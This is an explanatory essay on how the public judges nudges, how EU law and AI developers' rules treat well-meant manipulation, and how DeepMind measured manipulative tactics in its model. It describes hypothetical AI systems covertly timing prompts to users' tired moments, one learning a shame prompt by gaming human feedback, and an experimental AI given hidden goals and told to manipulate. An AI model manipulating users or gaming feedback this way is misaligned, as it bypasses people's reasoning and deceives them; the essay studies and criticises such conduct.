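Researchers have asked more than 20,000 ordinary people in 16 countries which nudges they approve of. Their answers give some idea of how the public would receive the craving-reducing system, although nobody can run Pettigrew's imaginary interview, in which people judge a nudge with all the evidence and no biases. Related experiments test whether people who like an aim also object less to the means.

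### What majorities accept and reject

In *Which Nudges Do People Like?*, Sunstein (2016) asked a national sample of Americans whether they approved of 34 hypothetical nudges. Majorities supported 22, which resembled policies that democracies have adopted or seriously considered, and opposed the other 12. In a companion article, *Do People Like Nudges?*, he reports that support crossed party lines. Some of the rejected nudges went against the interests or values of most people they would affect, such as giving men their wives' surnames by default. Others had goals that people considered illicit, such as favouring a religion or a political party.

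Reisch and Sunstein (2016), in *Do Europeans like nudges?*, asked Europeans about 13 of these policies and two new ones. In September 2015 they surveyed about 2,000 people in the United Kingdom and about 1,000 in each of five other countries. Respondents could only approve or disapprove, and were not told who had proposed a policy, what it would cost or how well it would work. The table gives approval rates for seven of the policies, with American figures from Sunstein's survey.

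| Policy | Italy | UK | France | Germany | Hungary | Denmark | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic campaign against phone use while driving | 87 | 88 | 86 | 82 | 76 | 81 | 85 |
| Calorie labels in chain restaurants | 86 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 63 | 87 |
| Green electricity by default | 74 | 65 | 57 | 67 | 65 | 55 | 67 |
| Open messages in cinemas against smoking and overeating | 77 | 67 | 66 | 63 | 40 | 35 | 53 |
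| Subliminal messages in cinemas against smoking and overeating | 54 | 49 | 40 | 42 | 37 | 25 | 41 |
| Carbon charge on air tickets by default | 40 | 46 | 34 | 43 | 18 | 35 | 36 |
| €50 donation on tax returns by default | 48 | 25 | 29 | 23 | 37 | 14 | 27 |

The two cinema policies have the same aim and setting but use different techniques. On a simple average of the six European countries, 58% approved of the open messages and 41% of the subliminal ones. At least one person in six must therefore have accepted the aim when the messages were open but objected when they were subliminal.

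Still, two people in five approved of hidden messages. They may have thought the messages weren't manipulative, or that they were manipulative but served a good cause. Reisch and Sunstein treat subliminal advertising as a defining example of manipulation, but they didn't ask respondents whether they agreed. The figures are therefore much better evidence of what people will accept than of what they consider manipulative.

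People also rejected defaults that took their money for a good cause. Reisch and Sunstein think the underlying principle is that nobody should use people's inertia to take what belongs to them, and suspect that it applies to time as well as money. If so, it counts more heavily against the engagement system, which takes up people's evenings, than against a system that leaves them more free time.

Attitudes vary more outside Europe and the United States. For *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?* (2017), Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber surveyed about 1,000 people in each of eight countries. Approval was unusually low in Japan and extremely high in China and South Korea. Majorities in China, Australia, Brazil and South Africa even approved of subliminal messages. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that some Chinese respondents may have been afraid to disapprove of a government policy.

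Trust in institutions may explain part of the variation. *Trusting nudges?* (Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser, 2019) reports surveys from 2017 and 2018 of 1,002 people in the Flemish part of Belgium, 966 in Denmark, 1,535 in Germany, 1,017 in South Korea and 1,012 in the United States. People who trusted public institutions more were more likely to approve of nudges. For an otherwise average respondent, the predicted chance of approving a policy to encourage green electricity defaults rose from about 55% at the lowest level of trust to almost 95% at the highest. This is a correlation, so a third factor could explain both trust and approval. But if trust affects approval, people might reject a craving-reducing system from a company they associate with addictive feeds and accept the same system from a hospital.

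### A nudge towards non-attachment

None of these surveys asked about weakening people's desires, but Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser expect most people to reject nudges that have illicit motives, violate rights, conflict with most choosers' interests or values, lack transparency, manipulate people, or take their property without explicit consent. The covert craving-reducing system lacks transparency. Whether people would also object to its aim probably depends on how that aim is described.

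"Helping people put their phones down at night" is a health aim. It resembles the campaigns against childhood obesity and distracted driving, which at least three quarters of people supported in all six European countries. "Freeing people from craving" is a Buddhist ideal, and a government that used nudges to promote it would be favouring a religion. It would also offend many people who see nothing wrong with longing for a bigger house or a league title. A private app would be harder to accuse of religious favouritism, since nobody has to install it. But users who installed it to sleep better might still object if it also tried to free them from craving.

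Designers could win people's approval for the system by mentioning only sleep. But people would have approved only what they had heard about, so their approval wouldn't justify the system later weakening someone's desire for a promotion.

Smaller changes in wording may not matter much. In *The impact on nudge acceptability judgements of framing and consultation of the targeted population*, Rafaï, Ribaillier and Jullien (2022) asked 171 people about four nudges, such as a lower default amount of sugar in university coffee machines. Some read that the nudge increased good behaviour and others that it reduced bad behaviour, with mixed effects on how acceptable they found it. But both descriptions gave the nudge the same purpose, whereas sleeping better and giving up attachment are different purposes.

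### Nudges aimed at oneself

People who support a nudge may be hoping that it will change somebody else. The evidence is also confused on whether people prefer nudges for their own good or nudges that help others. Hagman and colleagues surveyed 952 people in Sweden and the United States. *American attitudes toward nudges* (Jung and Mellers, 2016) reports that respondents preferred nudges for their own good, but Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber cite Hagman's study for the opposite finding.

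Gold, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, asked the question more directly. They asked 872 people in the United States and 843 in the United Kingdom how acceptable it would be to use psychological methods to change the participants' own behaviour. The methods were real, and included graphic pictures on cigarette packets. Each participant judged five, one each for exercise, diet, smoking, alcohol and personal finance. Some people saw only transparent methods, whose workings are easy to identify, and others saw only opaque ones.

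The transparent methods scored an average of 6.96 on a scale from 1 to 9, and the opaque ones 5.86. Exercise methods scored highest, at 7.28, and finance methods lowest, at 4.72. Every method scored above the midpoint except the opaque one for finance. So most people don't seem to mind others using psychology on them to improve their health, even when the method is hard to spot.

How well participants expected a method to work predicted its acceptability at least as well as how easily they could see how it worked. This was partly because people who expected a method to work were more likely to want to use it to change. When smokers judged anti-smoking methods, expected effectiveness made a large difference to acceptability, while transparency made no detectable difference. The reluctant scroller, who has deleted the video app twice, might likewise accept a covert prompt if they expected it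 to work.

But participants read a description of each method before they rated it, so the opaque methods were not really hidden from them. Gold and colleagues also point out that surveys may understate the importance of transparency, because filling in a questionnaire doesn't feel like being manipulated.

Sunstein's *People Prefer System 2 Nudges (Kind Of)* reports a similar result from a national survey of Americans. In important contexts, majorities preferred nudges that engage deliberation, such as factual information, to those that work automatically, such as graphic warnings. Many changed their minds when asked to assume that the automatic nudges worked much better. People might likewise prefer the recall prompt to the disgust prompt until they heard that the disgust prompt got more users to go to bed.

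People might support the recall prompt less because its timing is secret. *Which nudges get support?* (2025), a survey of 135 people, divided nudges by whether they were transparent and whether they worked through deliberate or automatic thinking. When health and sustainability nudges were combined, people gave least support to hidden nudges that worked through deliberate thinking. The recall prompt arguably belongs in that group, because it is a truthful message sent at a secretly chosen weak moment. However, this ranking did not clearly hold for health nudges alone.

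### Whether it works and who is behind it

Most of this research concerns health. In *The acceptability of behavioural interventions in financial decision-making*, de Jonge and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 studies of which interventions people find acceptable. Eleven dealt only with health, mostly healthy eating, and none dealt only with finance. Much of the general approval of nudges may therefore reflect the fact that hardly anyone opposes healthy eating.

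The team then surveyed 684 members of a consumer panel run by the Dutch financial regulator, mostly older men with a keen interest in money. Average approval of the seven techniques ranged from 2.83 to 3.67 on a five-point scale, which seemed lower than is usual for health nudges. Information was rated highest, and messages about what other people do were rated lowest. "Three friends have finished their evening meditation" is a message of that kind.

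The review's most consistent finding was that people approve more of interventions they expect to work. All of this evidence is correlational, so people may also expect more from methods they already like. The Dutch respondents thought every technique would influence other people more than themselves, a common belief psychologists call the third-person effect. They found a technique more acceptable the more they expected it to influence their own decisions. But for messages about what others do, and for changes in how options are presented, those who expected more influence on other people approved less. Perhaps they worried that others are easily led.

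Evidence is mixed on whether approval depends on who does the nudging. Most of the studies in the review found less support for nudges by governments than for the same nudges by companies or experts. The Dutch survey found almost no difference between policymakers and financial companies, and Gold and colleagues found only a tiny one between researchers, advertisers and the government. All of Gold and colleagues' participants had read that the methods were meant to help people make the best decisions for their own wellbeing, so they may have had little reason to distrust the advertisers.

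De Jonge and colleagues also describe research by Bang, Shu and Weber, who concluded that the nudger's perceived motives matter more than the nudger's identity. People accepted nudges more readily when they thought the motive wasn't financial. By that reasoning, they would accept a free craving-reducing app more readily than one with a subscription.

### Partisan nudge bias

People who dislike the aim of a nudge may also think worse of the technique itself, even when it is used for other purposes. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) tested this in four experiments in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions* and called the effect partisan nudge bias.

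In the first study, 462 American adults read neutral descriptions of five techniques: automatic enrolment, prompts to make a plan, public commitments, emphasising losses, and telling people what others do. The researchers randomly paired the techniques with examples of their use. Two examples had goals that liberals tend to favour, namely getting more poor people to claim food stamps and more pupils to attend safe-sex education. Two had goals that conservatives tend to favour, namely getting more rich people to claim tax breaks on capital gains and more pupils to attend classes on intelligent design, the view that life shows signs of a designer. A fifth gave no specific goal.

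The researchers then reminded participants that the technique had many other uses, and asked what they thought of it as a general approach, "putting this particular example aside". Participants rated how much they supported and opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative it was. The researchers averaged the six ratings after reversing the scores on the negative ones.

The other experiments used only automatic enrolment. In the second, 355 adults read about a real law, enforced by both the Bush and Obama administrations, that encouraged employers to enrol staff in pension plans. Some learned that the Bush administration had enforced it, and others that the Obama administration had. The last two experiments had officials and mayors as participants and again varied the goal. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher people at each end of the political scale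 rated the technique when the example suited their politics.

| Participants | What varied | Very liberal | Very conservative | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 462 US adults | Liberal or conservative goals | 0.62 | 0.26 | < 0.001 |
| 355 US adults | Obama or Bush | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 107 senior state and local officials | Food stamps or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.017 |
| 48 US mayors | Safe sex or intelligent design | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.079 |

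If the standard deviation were 0.8 points on the five-point scale, 0.62 would mean a shift of about half a point. The figures are estimates for the most partisan participants, and moderates showed much less bias. The first experiment provides the strongest evidence. The result for the mayors could easily be due to chance, and the second result is borderline, since its P value rises to 0.12 when the analysis includes the 73 people who already knew about the law.

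The first two experiments also included descriptions with no partisan cue. In the first, every participant judged one of the five techniques described without a specific goal. In the second, a separate group read about the pension law without learning which president had enforced it. Liberals and conservatives gave about equal ratings in both cases. People with libertarian views were somewhat less favourable even without an example (a correlation of −0.22), so some objections rested on principle. But when there was an example, people's opinion of its goal predicted their ratings better than libertarian views did (0.30 against −0.10).

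### Do people misjudge the technique?

Suppose a liberal reads about automatic enrolment in a tax break for the rich and then calls automatic enrolment manipulative. This might be reasonable, because the purpose of an influence may be part of what makes it manipulative. Cohen's list of features, for instance, includes whether the effects are unwanted. Alternatively, the liberal may have judged the tax break when the survey asked about the technique. Tannenbaum and colleagues favour this explanation, which psychologists call attribute substitution.

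The survey's wording supports them. It asked whether automatic enrolment in general was manipulative, not whether it was manipulative to enrol rich people in a tax break automatically. Automatic enrolment in general has the same range of purposes whichever example someone reads, so even a person who thinks aims matter should have given much the same rating in either case.

One defence of the participants is that they could reasonably treat their example as evidence of how officials would use the technique. They didn't know their example had been chosen at random, and officials who use a technique for one cause you dislike may well use it for others. This defence is weaker for the officials in the third experiment, 76% of whom said they could directly affect policy and so had some say over how their governments would use the technique.

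The researchers assigned the examples at random, so we can be fairly confident that the examples caused the difference in ratings. The design can't show whether people were confused or were inferring something about future uses. It also can't show whether people would call a particular use more manipulative because of its aim, since nobody asked them. The main results combine the "manipulative" rating with the others. The ratings tended to move together, so the "manipulative" rating probably shifted too, but we don't know by how much.

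A more direct test would use the two notifications that arrive at twenty to eleven, "Three friends just posted" and "Three friends have finished their evening meditation". Participants would learn that the same model had chosen the same weak moment for both, then rate how manipulative each message was. Some would see only one message. Others would see both side by side, which Tannenbaum and colleagues recommend as a way to help people discount irrelevant information. If people who saw both still rated the meditation message as less manipulative, they would be judging, on reflection, that its aim was relevant. If the difference appeared only among people who saw one message, those people had probably been reporting how much they liked its aim.

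People who are happy with how much they scroll and people who want to cut down might well disagree in such a test, much as liberals and conservatives did. A company that asked only those who wanted to cut down would then get a favourable answer.

### Why majority approval isn't consent

Suppose an app has 700 light users and 300 heavy ones, and only the heavy users would receive prompts meant to reduce their cravings. If 80% of the light users and 40% of the heavy users approve of the prompts, the company can truthfully announce that 68% of its users approve, even though most of the people who would receive the prompts do not.

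Surveys show signs of this pattern. Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser found that smokers were less favourable to campaigns against smoking, and that people who often drank alcohol were less favourable to nudges in general. Gold and colleagues cite a review which found that support for government measures on health-related behaviour was highest among people who didn't engage in it.

Even a majority of the people affected by a nudge can't consent for the rest. Gold and colleagues describe a workplace that set its adjustable desks to standing height by default. The share of staff who worked standing up rose from 1.8% to 13.1%. When asked, 56.5% of employees said it was acceptable to influence them unconsciously in this way, but more than two in five did not.

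Governments often have to rely on majorities because people share the same cafeteria counter or tax forms. An app can treat each user differently, so its designers have no comparable reason to let some users decide for others. Consulting a few representatives doesn't solve the problem either. When Rafaï and colleagues told participants that representatives of the target group had taken part in the decision to introduce a nudge, participants didn't reliably find the nudge more acceptable, and in some cases may have found it less so.

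Finding something acceptable is also different from agreeing to it. You may think it's fine for doctors to bring up their patients' weight without agreeing to have your own doctor text you about it. The people in Gold and colleagues' study said that certain methods would be acceptable, which is closer to consent than approving of a national policy is. But they didn't authorise anyone to start using them, and they had no way to set limits or change their minds later.

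A survey can still help a company decide whether to build such a system and how to describe it. If 80% of users say they would welcome the prompts, the company has little to lose by asking each user whether they want them, and it will find out which users don't.

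## How law and AI developers' rules treat good intentions

A company that never asks its users for consent may still be acting legally. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI, but only when it is likely to cause significant harm, so a system meant to do people good may fall outside the ban.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On 4 February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how to interpret the ban. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur says on its page *Prohibited practices* that these guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the law differently.

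### What the AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act covers manipulation in general. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
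4. The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to those people or to others.

The second condition concerns the techniques a system uses. According to the Commission, manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence. Choosing 10:40 because the user is tired then seems to fit this description, whichever system does it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, and that the European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. Without that addition, the law would probably not have covered "Three friends just posted" or the disgust prompt, since users can see both.

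A system can count as manipulative even if nobody intended it to be. The Commission says that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they "game" the human feedback it is trained on, which is how the craving-reducing system learned to use the shame prompt. A provider has a defence if the manipulative behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate precautions against harm, but designers who never read the system's messages would find that defence hard to argue.

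Either the objective or the effect is enough to meet the third condition. An informed decision requires knowing, among other things, how the AI may be affecting one's behaviour, and users of the two covert systems don't know this. However, their ability to make an informed decision has to be substantially impaired. One notification that a user can swipe away may not qualify, but six months of prompts that adapt to every refusal might. Authorities would normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react. If the manipulation is highly personalised, they can look at particular individuals instead, which would help the one user in ten whom the system has learned to shame.

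The table shows how the four conditions might apply if each system works as its designers expect.

| Condition | Engagement system | Craving-reducing system |
|---|---|---|
| **Supply or use of an AI system** | Met | Met |
| **Manipulative technique** | Probably met, because of the timing | Probably met, because of the timing |
| **Distorted decision** | Possibly met after months of prompts | Possibly met after months of prompts |
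| **Significant harm** | Met for some users, such as those who develop severe insomnia | Rarely met |

### How beneficial manipulation gets through

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission suggests judging its significance by how severe and long-lasting it is, whether it builds up over time, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. However many people are affected, the effect on individuals must be significant. An engagement system that deprived a million people of twenty minutes of sleep a night might therefore be legal, while one that drove a few hundred people into depression might not. The harm requirement leaves a good deal of ordinary engagement design legal, as well as manipulation with a better purpose.

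In one of the Commission's examples, a wellbeing chatbot is meant to help people live healthily, but it exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise too hard without rest or water. The chatbot is illegal if the provider could reasonably expect some users to suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, and took no proper precautions, even though nobody intended the harm.

In the second, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. They suffer some discomfort and stress, but the Commission thinks the long-term health benefits outweigh this, so the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm and the ban doesn't apply. The craving-reducing system looks very similar. It could send the disgust prompt every night without breaching Article 5(1)(a) if its users only felt queasy and slept better.

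The Commission discusses the second chatbot, which reduces cravings, under manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. It doesn't deny that the chatbot is manipulative. This fits the view of philosophers who think an influence can be manipulative even if it benefits the person, but the law doesn't prohibit such manipulation. The chatbot's legality therefore doesn't show that it isn't manipulative.

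The reasoning also depends on smoking being an easy case, since almost everyone agrees that quitting is good for people. The Commission adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence decisions "beyond promoting healthy habits". The example would be harder to apply to a system that also weakened a user's desire for a promotion. If the user was happier without the ambition but earned less, the authorities would have to decide whether the lost income was a significant harm and whether peace of mind outweighed it. Article 5 itself contains no method for weighing a benefit against a harm.

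### Consent and medical treatment

A better defence of the open system is that it doesn't manipulate anyone. In another of the Commission's examples, an AI uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster. The Commission doesn't consider this manipulative if the system is transparent and users freely choose it after learning how it works. Someone who knowingly signs up for prompts at weak moments is in much the same position. The language learners know that the system uses subliminal cues but can't notice each one, so in Bovens's terms the technique is announced but its individual uses are not. For the Commission, that can be enough when people have also agreed to the technique.

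Recital 29, part of the Act's introductory explanation of its rules, also protects lawful medical treatment. For example, a therapist could use subliminal AI techniques to treat a mental illness if the treatment met medical standards and the patient or a legal representative gave explicit consent. This protection doesn't cover a wellness app just because sleep is good for people. The recital also protects common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising, which are not harmful manipulation merely because they try to persuade.

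The guidelines contain two different reasons for allowing an influence that improves someone's health. The first is that its means may be acceptable if there is consent and openness. The second is that, even without consent and openness, when the means may still be manipulative, the harm is too small for a ban. Because of this second reason, Article 5 gives companies no incentive to make such a covert system open.

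### Which vulnerabilities count

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities that come from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It too applies only when the system materially distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. But it doesn't require the system to impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups may already be less able to protect themselves.

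This list is much narrower than the philosophical idea of a weakness. It omits tiredness at 10:40, and the Commission explicitly excludes loneliness because anyone can be lonely. Offering Luna to a lonely user at one in the morning could still fall under Article 5(1)(a). Temporary unemployment and heavy debt may count as specific economic situations, so a lender that used AI to target desperate people with predatory loans could break the law. A savings app that targeted the same people would be safe if saving helped them, but less safe if it foreseeably led them to save their rent money.

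Children have stronger protection. One of the Commission's examples is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play, with serious effects on sleep, health and schoolwork. The developer of a meditation app that used the same kind of rewards for teenagers would have to show that its effects were different. Describing the app as meditation wouldn't be enough if teenagers lost sleep worrying about their streaks.

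### Consumer law and addictive design

A system that doesn't violate the AI Act can still break other laws. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices whether or not they cause significant harm. The EU's Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead people if a company presents it in a distorting way. That could be a problem for a commercial app that sent the recall prompt only after miserable nights and never mentioned the enjoyable ones.

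On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the main directive in this area with a Digital Fairness Act. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the main provisions. Article 10 would ban any trader from designing or running an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". An existing ban with similar wording covers only online platforms and excludes practices that fall under other consumer or data protection rules. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

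The new ban has no exception for manipulation that helps people, so it comes closer than the AI Act to a rule about means. It also covers designs likely to distort consumers' economic behaviour in other ways. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, so a company couldn't defend its notifications by saying that another hour of scrolling costs the user nothing. The ban might also cover a subscription app that manipulated people into giving up scrolling, since stopping is a decision about a service too. A charity that gave the app away might argue that the ban didn't apply to it because it wasn't a trader.

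The proposal would also extend vulnerability beyond age, infirmity and credulity to include a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement. Recent bereavement might qualify, but ordinary evening tiredness probably wouldn't. According to the blog, the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on such advertising doesn't include that ban.

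The EU is also starting to regulate addictive design by name. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, report that this proposal and the KIDS Act, another recent proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions. Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, reported that drafts of the Digital Fairness Act seen by the news agency AFP gave users a right to turn off addictive features. If streaks count as addictive features, a meditation app may have to let users turn them off, however good its reasons for using them.

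In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much responsibility with users. Her criticism applies especially to systems that change users' preferences, since these may also remove the wish to switch them off.

### A right not to be manipulated

Sunstein proposes a more general protection, a moral right not to be manipulated by governments or companies. He defines manipulation as influence that doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection, so officials can violate this right even when they are trying to make people healthier.

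Sunstein is more cautious about creating a legal right not to be manipulated. Lying isn't illegal in general, and a law against all manipulation would be vague and cover far too much ordinary behaviour. He would start by prohibiting particular practices, especially those that get people to part with money or time without really agreeing to it, which he compares to theft. The threats addressed in his book *Manipulation* include dark patterns, which are designs that trick people into giving up time and money.

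A legal right of this kind would suit the case of the engagement system, since the company profits from hours that users later regret spending. It would be harder to apply to the craving-reducing system, because an app that is free and gives people more time takes neither the money nor the time that this version of the right protects. Someone who was happy scrolling has lost a pleasure, but legislators are much less likely to ban that than a hidden fee. Benevolent manipulators would therefore violate Sunstein's moral right, often without violating the legal one.

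### Google DeepMind's test for manipulation

AI developers have to decide what to look for before a product has harmed anyone. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind did this for its Gemini 3 Pro model. They define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably because they think the process is always harmful in some way.

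Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm and consider it pro tanto harmful even if the person ends up better off. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation changes what someone believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. On this view, the disgust prompt causes process harm every time it works by exaggeration, but may never cause outcome harm. Akbulut and colleagues contrast their approach with the AI Act, which requires significant harm. They also say that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society, which addresses the case of a million people losing twenty minutes of sleep.

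The team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each person gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third then read a set of one-sided information cards. The others discussed the topic with the AI, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to put more money into a particular fund. One version of the AI was also told to use manipulative tactics, while the other was instead told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Afterwards, people gave their opinions again and could act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

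To measure the process, another AI model checked every reply about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the AI had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal.

More manipulation didn't reliably make the AI more persuasive. On public policy, both versions changed opinions more than the cards did, but neither was significantly better than the other. On investments, the more manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions people already held, but not at reversing them or getting people to stake money. On supplements, the more manipulative version reversed more preferences than the other version or the cards. The less manipulative version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Results also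 varied by country, with India usually differing from the other two.

The findings on public policy weaken the argument that a well-meaning designer needs guilt and fear to get results. They don't show that an AI that was open about its goal would work as well, because both versions hid theirs. The measure of success also includes honest persuasion, so a successful conversation didn't necessarily succeed through manipulation.

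The study used any change in the direction of the AI's goal as a stand-in for outcome harm, whether the AI steered someone towards the safer fund or the risky one. This was reasonable, since researchers shouldn't cause serious harm to measure it, but it means we can't tell from the experiments whether well-intentioned manipulation leaves people better off.

The process measure would be more useful for checking a craving-reducing system. It should flag "Most people have grown out of this by now" as pressure to conform, and a message about a disappointed daughter as an appeal to guilt. But the recall prompt contains none of the eight tactics, and a developer who examined only the words would miss that the system had waited until the user was tired.

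### What developers tell their models

Some developers also write rules for their models to follow. Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that it uses to train its Claude models. Under it, whether influence is acceptable depends mostly on the means used. Claude shouldn't exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and should appeal to emotions only when this is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. These limits apply even when the purpose is kind, so they would rule out the disgust prompt and, very probably, the secret timing of the recall prompt.

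Anthropic's constitution judges engagement partly by people's long-term interests. The company wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who is good for them, not because they feel compelled to. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. This standard would favour a system that helped the reluctant scroller, but Claude would have to help without manipulation.

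In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The spec now has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and models should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what those people value. Within OpenAI's limits, the user's own aims therefore matter more than aims a benefactor has chosen for them. A model could help the reluctant scroller who asked to watch less. It would have much less reason to weaken the contented scroller's interest in the videos, even if it aimed to improve their sleep and had correctly predicted that they would thank it in six months.
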